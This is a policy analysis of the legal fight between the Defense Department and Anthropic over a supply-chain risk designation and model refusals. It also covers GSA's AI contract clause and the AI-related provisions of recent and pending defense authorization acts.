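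Like Anthropic, every other major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and OpenAI claims more control over its safeguards on DOD's networks than Anthropic had. On the majority's reasoning, DOD could probably call those safeguards a risk too if it had a dispute with OpenAI. CCIA, a technology trade association, objects in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of where they stand.

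A developer can reduce this danger somewhat in its agreement with DOD. The agreement could list the kinds of request the model refuses, record that DOD tested and accepted those refusals, and require notice before they change. DOD would then find it harder to call a listed refusal an unwanted function. A court could weigh these terms against a claim by DOD that a refusal surprised it, though the terms could not take away DOD's power under the statute. The agreement could also name less severe measures, such as a planned handover to another supplier, and DOD would have to explain why it rejected them.

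### Whether other developers will still bargain

Supporters of the designation say it solves a problem that ordinary competition does not. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief for the government in Washington, accepted in an institute statement that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But he argued that a supplier whose product is built into military systems should not also hold a "private veto over lawful operations". His argument is persuasive once commanders depend on a model, because refusing then can do far more harm than refusing at the start. It is less persuasive as a reason to exclude a company that has offered to keep the service running until a replacement is ready.

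In a brief that Lin quoted, the trade associations warned that their own members, and by extension any company that sells to DOD, could be treated as Anthropic was without prior "findings or process". They described terminated contracts, frozen partnerships and companies that did not know what to do about products already built with Claude's help. These groups represent companies that profit from looser government control, and some of the disruption they described came from the secondary boycott, which is now blocked. But their objection to the lack of prior process still applies to the exclusion in Washington, where DOD gave its reasons after acting.

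AEI's *When Anthropic and the Pentagon Went to War* accepts DOD's position that the state should decide on lawful military uses, but objects to retaliation against a company that refuses the new terms. It also doubts that removing a vendor's limits gives the government the technical competence to use a model well.

A threat of designation could change a negotiation because the developer could lose far more than the contract is worth. Anthropic estimated that it would lose "multiple billions of dollars" of revenue in 2026 if all the measures stood, which is at least ten times the $200 million ceiling of its DOD agreement. A developer that saw a 10 percent chance of losing $2 billion would face an expected loss of $200 million, equal to that ceiling. The loss from a section 4713 exclusion alone should be smaller, because the company can still sell to civilian agencies and to contractors for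 other work. The government pointed to reports that Anthropic's revenue grew in the spring, but Lin gave these little weight because the injunction was already protecting the company.

Anthropic argues in its rehearing petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, without any evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The statute still requires written findings. But Lin found under section 3252 that Hegseth had made the finding on lesser measures with no sign that he had considered them, so the requirement restrains DOD only if a court is willing to examine the basis for the findings.

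There is little direct evidence of how other developers have responded. Eight companies accepted "lawful operational use" in May, two months after the designations, but they also had competitors ready to take the work, and xAI had agreed to similar terms before the dispute reached a crisis. OpenAI won its extra wording on surveillance in the same week that DOD designated Anthropic, so DOD was still willing to negotiate limits with a company that had accepted its basic standard. A developer could reasonably conclude that it should ask for restrictions privately, before the military depends on its model. The public would then learn even less about which limits companies had sought and which they had given up.

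## Setting limits by statute or standard clause

Tillipman calls setting rules through deals with single vendors "regulation by contract", and considers it "profoundly inadequate" for surveillance and autonomous weapons. An agreement binds only the parties that sign it, so if one developer's terms forbid a use, the military can switch to a model from another developer whose terms do not. The parties can also change the terms in private. The public learned of OpenAI's contract language on surveillance from March because Sam Altman posted an internal memo on X, and OpenAI and DOD could remove that language without announcing it. Where a limit refers to existing law, DOD also gets to interpret it first.

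A statute avoids most of these problems. Congress debates it in public, it can bind every military office regardless of vendor, and it lasts until Congress changes it. Tillipman accepts that the Fourth Amendment and the surveillance statutes bind the government whatever a contract says. She objects that officials and vendors are now working out between themselves how those laws apply to new AI capabilities. The administration is also removing FAR requirements that no statute demands, so more depends on what each vendor can negotiate.

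### The case for contracts

Legislation is slow, and Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) acknowledge in *The NDAA* that standards written into it can quickly become outdated and are then hard to adjust. In December 2025 Congress gave DOD until June 2027 to develop a standard way of assessing AI models. By contrast, OpenAI and DOD agreed within days on a limit covering purchased data.

The parties to a contract can also write terms for one model on one network, and can address a practice that Congress has not, such as analyzing data from brokers. The developer knows where its model fails, while legislators could hardly have set an acceptable error rate for a model that did not exist when they voted.

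These are good reasons to leave technical matters such as testing, updates and known faults to contracts, but they apply less well to surveillance, because whether the government may search Americans' location data does not depend on which model runs the search. DOD's main complaint about Anthropic was that an unelected company was making policy, and Amodei has complained that surveillance law is out of date. Both complaints are also reasons for Congress to decide the matter. Until it does, a contract term may be the only limit available.

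DOD's lawyers would still be the first to interpret a new statute, and a dispute over a classified program might never reach a court. But the text would be public, and Congress or an inspector general could check whether DOD was complying without waiting for a developer to complain.

### Which rules reach an OT

A clause in the FAR or DFARS applies to standard contracts, but it binds the parties in an OT only if they copy it into their agreement. A statute that regulates DOD's own conduct applies regardless of how DOD bought the model.

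Such a statute would also change what "any lawful use" permits. If Congress banned the use of AI to search purchased location data on Americans, DOD would lose permission for those searches under every agreement with that wording, without anyone having to sign an amendment. But a law that regulated only "contracts" might miss OTs, which section 4021 sets apart from contracts.

### GSA's clause for civilian AI purchases

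GSA tried to set standard terms for AI bought through its contracts. Its March 2026 draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, favored the government more than the language OpenAI has published from its DOD agreement. The draft included a license to use the AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" throughout the contract, and said the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the "discretionary policies" of the contractor or the company supplying the AI.

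GSA added that the ban on refusals did not require anyone to retrain a model or alter its weights. A developer could therefore argue that the ban applied only to separate classifiers and filters, not to refusals trained into the model. An agency could answer that a trained refusal still broke the rule, even if the agency could not demand retraining. The clause would have overridden any conflicting usage policy, but an agency and a contractor could agree to revise the license terms, including the ban, for a particular order.

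The draft also gave agencies protections that DOD would have to negotiate in an OT. Contractors had to make a reasonable effort to let agencies try a major new model for 30 days before withdrawing the old one. If they identified a change that weakened safety guardrails, they had to report it within seven days. Agencies could test the deployed system at any time with their own secret benchmarks.

The "eyes off" rules would have made it harder for developers to detect misuse, because their staff could have read government prompts and outputs only when strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to an incident.

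GSA retreated after companies objected. On March 19 it extended the comment period to April 3 and dropped the clause from the next update of its schedule contracts, according to *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026). The June revision limited the license to each contract's purposes and scope, and Crowell & Moring note that it also excused contractors from disclosing model weights. The contractors' association PSC (2026) welcomed the narrower license, but Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule.

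GSA issued the final clause around the end of September as a class deviation. It became mandatory for new contracts on October 19, and contracting officers may add it to existing ones. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) summarizes the final text without mentioning the license for any lawful purpose or the ban on refusals, which suggests that GSA dropped both. The clause keeps the seven-day notice of weaker guardrails. The government may now suspend use of a model "at any time", whereas the June draft tied suspension to unresolved performance problems. An agency that dislikes a model's refusals can therefore stop using the model, which is a much milder power than forcing the developer to remove the refusals.

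The GSA clause still takes precedence over conflicting terms of service and other commercial agreements, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. But without a license for any lawful purpose, the clause has fewer terms that could conflict with a vendor's usage policy.

Outsiders had far more influence on this text than on any DOD agreement. GSA took comments on two drafts and received more than 75 in the summer alone. Tillipman proposed a test for deciding which records reveal how the government works, and the final clause contains a very similar definition. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, quotes Tillipman as relieved that GSA had cut most references to "unbiased AI principles", a requirement based on a presidential order. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, still objected that the government may test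 models for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase she found unclear.

GSA's clause does not apply to OTs. It would cover DOD offices that order AI from the GSA schedule once GSA adds it to the schedule, which GSA planned to do on November 6. Overall, the clause strengthens the government's position, though much less than the March draft would have. It is less durable than a statute because GSA can rescind it. A formal rulemaking with another round of public comment is due to follow, but GSA has set no dates.

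### What Congress has enacted and proposed

Congress sets policy for DOD each year in a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). According to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, the fiscal 2026 act became Public Law 119-60 on December 18, 2025. That was about two months before the break with Anthropic. The act has nearly two dozen AI provisions, many meant to speed up adoption. Basumallik and colleagues examine five of them most closely, and none of the five bans mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons.

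As of mid-October, the full House had passed its fiscal 2027 bill, H.R. 8800, but the Senate version, S. 4784, had passed only the Armed Services Committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The separate bill that funds DOD was also behind schedule. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026) was still a committee draft on November 15.

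The table covers the measures that most affect safety terms. The House entries come from committee drafts, so their content may have changed before the vote.

| Measure | What it does | Does it reach OTs? | Whom it strengthens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026, section 1513 (law) | Requires DOD to set security practices for AI contractors | Possibly; DOD may amend the DFARS "or take other similar action" | The government |
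| Fiscal 2026, section 1533 (law) | Requires DOD to assess its major AI systems by January 2028 | Yes; it covers systems in use, however DOD bought them | DOD, and Congress through briefings |
| Fiscal 2026, section 1535 (law) | Requires senior officials to report on policy for advanced AI by January 31, 2027 | Only indirectly, by shaping DOD policy | Congress |
| Fiscal 2026, section 1061 (law) | Requires DOD to tell Congress when it waives its autonomous weapons directive | Yes; it covers the weapon, not the contract | Congress |
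| Fiscal 2027, limit on designations (bill) | Stops the government from designating a domestic company a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms | Yes; a designation applies to the company | Developers |
| Fiscal 2027, Senate rules on AI in weapons (bill) | Requires rules on testing, verification and human oversight before prototyping or fielding | Probably, since the rules start at the prototype | DOD's testers |
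| Fiscal 2027, Senate change on technical data (bill) | Makes contractors justify restrictions on technical data | Unclear | The government |
| Fiscal 2027, House section 802 (bill) | Limits certain clauses in commercial contracts | No | Commercial vendors |
| Fiscal 2027, House section 1501 (bill) | Creates a DOD program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities | Probably, if it covers every system DOD uses | Whoever receives the reports |

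Section 1533 could give DOD the independent evidence about its models that it now lacks. However, Congress set no performance standards, and its definition of a major system excludes systems used only for research or testing and those with fewer than 500 DOD users a year. An OT prototype that 50 analysts used to choose targets would therefore not count. Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful systems may have very few users.

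Under section 1061, DOD must notify the defense committees within 30 days of waiving its directive on autonomous weapons. The notice must be unclassified and give the reason for the waiver, the weapon it covers and how long it will last. An earlier act requires a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive. The limit on directing weapons in OpenAI's agreement depends partly on DOD policy. If DOD loosened that policy, Congress would learn of it soon afterward, but these provisions would not let it block the change.

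The House may prompt such a change. A House Armed Services Committee document lists a section on updating DOD's policy for autonomous and AI-enabled systems, next to one on deploying new models rapidly. An update could tighten or loosen OpenAI's limit without anyone amending the agreement.

The Senate's proposed weapons rules, as summarized by PolicyRisk, come closest to putting one of Anthropic's two limits into law. They would require human oversight but might not ban fully autonomous weapons. No measure in the table stops the military from analyzing purchased data on Americans.

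The limit on designations responds to Anthropic's case. By late July, a fiscal 2027 defense bill contained language that would add this limit to the supply-chain statute. If Congress amends only 10 U.S.C. 3252, one of the two exclusion statutes, it will reinforce Judge Lin's ruling but leave the exclusion under the other, section 4713, in force.

Even an amendment to section 4713 might not have protected Anthropic, because the D.C. Circuit did not rely on the contract terms alone. DOD could again cite a model's refusals. To prevent that, Congress would have to make the amendment cover safeguards that a developer has openly disclosed. DOD would reasonably object that a disclosed safeguard can still stop a model from working during an operation.

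Two other proposals could affect contract negotiations. The House Armed Services Committee's *HR 8800 National Defense Authorization Act For Fiscal Year 2027 Chairman Mark* includes section 802, which could make it harder for DOD to impose an "any lawful use" clause in a commercial purchase, depending on which clauses the section covers. It also includes section 813, which would amend the OT authority itself. The Senate Armed Services Committee's data proposal would help DOD maintain its own equipment, but if the law treated model weights as technical data, a developer might have to justify withholding them.

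### Acquisition reform, testing and disclosure

Congress was asking DOD to assess AI more carefully while reducing what contractors must disclose. Before the fiscal 2026 bill passed, Gledhill argued in *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe* that it would remove cost data DOD needs to negotiate fair prices and weaken tests of whether a product works as promised and meets the military's needs.

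Congress enacted major changes to contractors' cost rules. According to Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, contractors now have to submit certified cost or pricing data only on contracts above $10 million, up from $2.5 million. The threshold for full coverage under the cost accounting standards rises from $50 million to $100 million. Greenberg Traurig's *FY 2026 NDAA* adds that nontraditional contractors are now exempt from those standards.

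These rules concern money, and most of them already did not apply to OTs. But they could indirectly lead to more AI purchases through OTs. Nontraditional status depends on avoiding full coverage, so the higher threshold and the new exemption allow more companies to qualify. A developer may keep the status even as its defense business grows.

Cuts to testing affect safety more directly. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has "sharply curtailed" department-wide work on testing major weapons and assessing risks to civilians. It also questions whether the Pentagon can get enough data from vendors' proprietary systems to monitor how well those systems perform. As a warning, it cites autonomous drones that American start-ups sent to Ukraine, which made frequent errors, were hard to repair and failed against fairly basic jamming.

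Supporters of the reforms answer that delays also waste money and lead to deaths. The final act adopted parts of two reform bills, the SPEED and FoRGED acts, to fix a system that Holland & Knight (2025) describes as "slow and rigid". Lawmakers said they wanted to improve efficiency and encourage innovation, and technology companies argued that simpler rules would get useful tools to troops sooner. Palantir's Shyam Sankar blames excessive regulation and bureaucracy for the West's loss of deterrence against China.

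The reformers have a good case on cost paperwork, especially when several AI companies are competing and DOD can compare their prices. Their case is much weaker on testing, because competition does not show whether a model will misidentify a target, and soldiers may discover the fault only in combat. DOD also needs capable testers to find the kind of hidden change it feared Anthropic might make. The Senate committee's fiscal 2027 bill would add accountability measures for the reforms, but Congress has given DOD until January 2028 to finish assessing its major AI systems.
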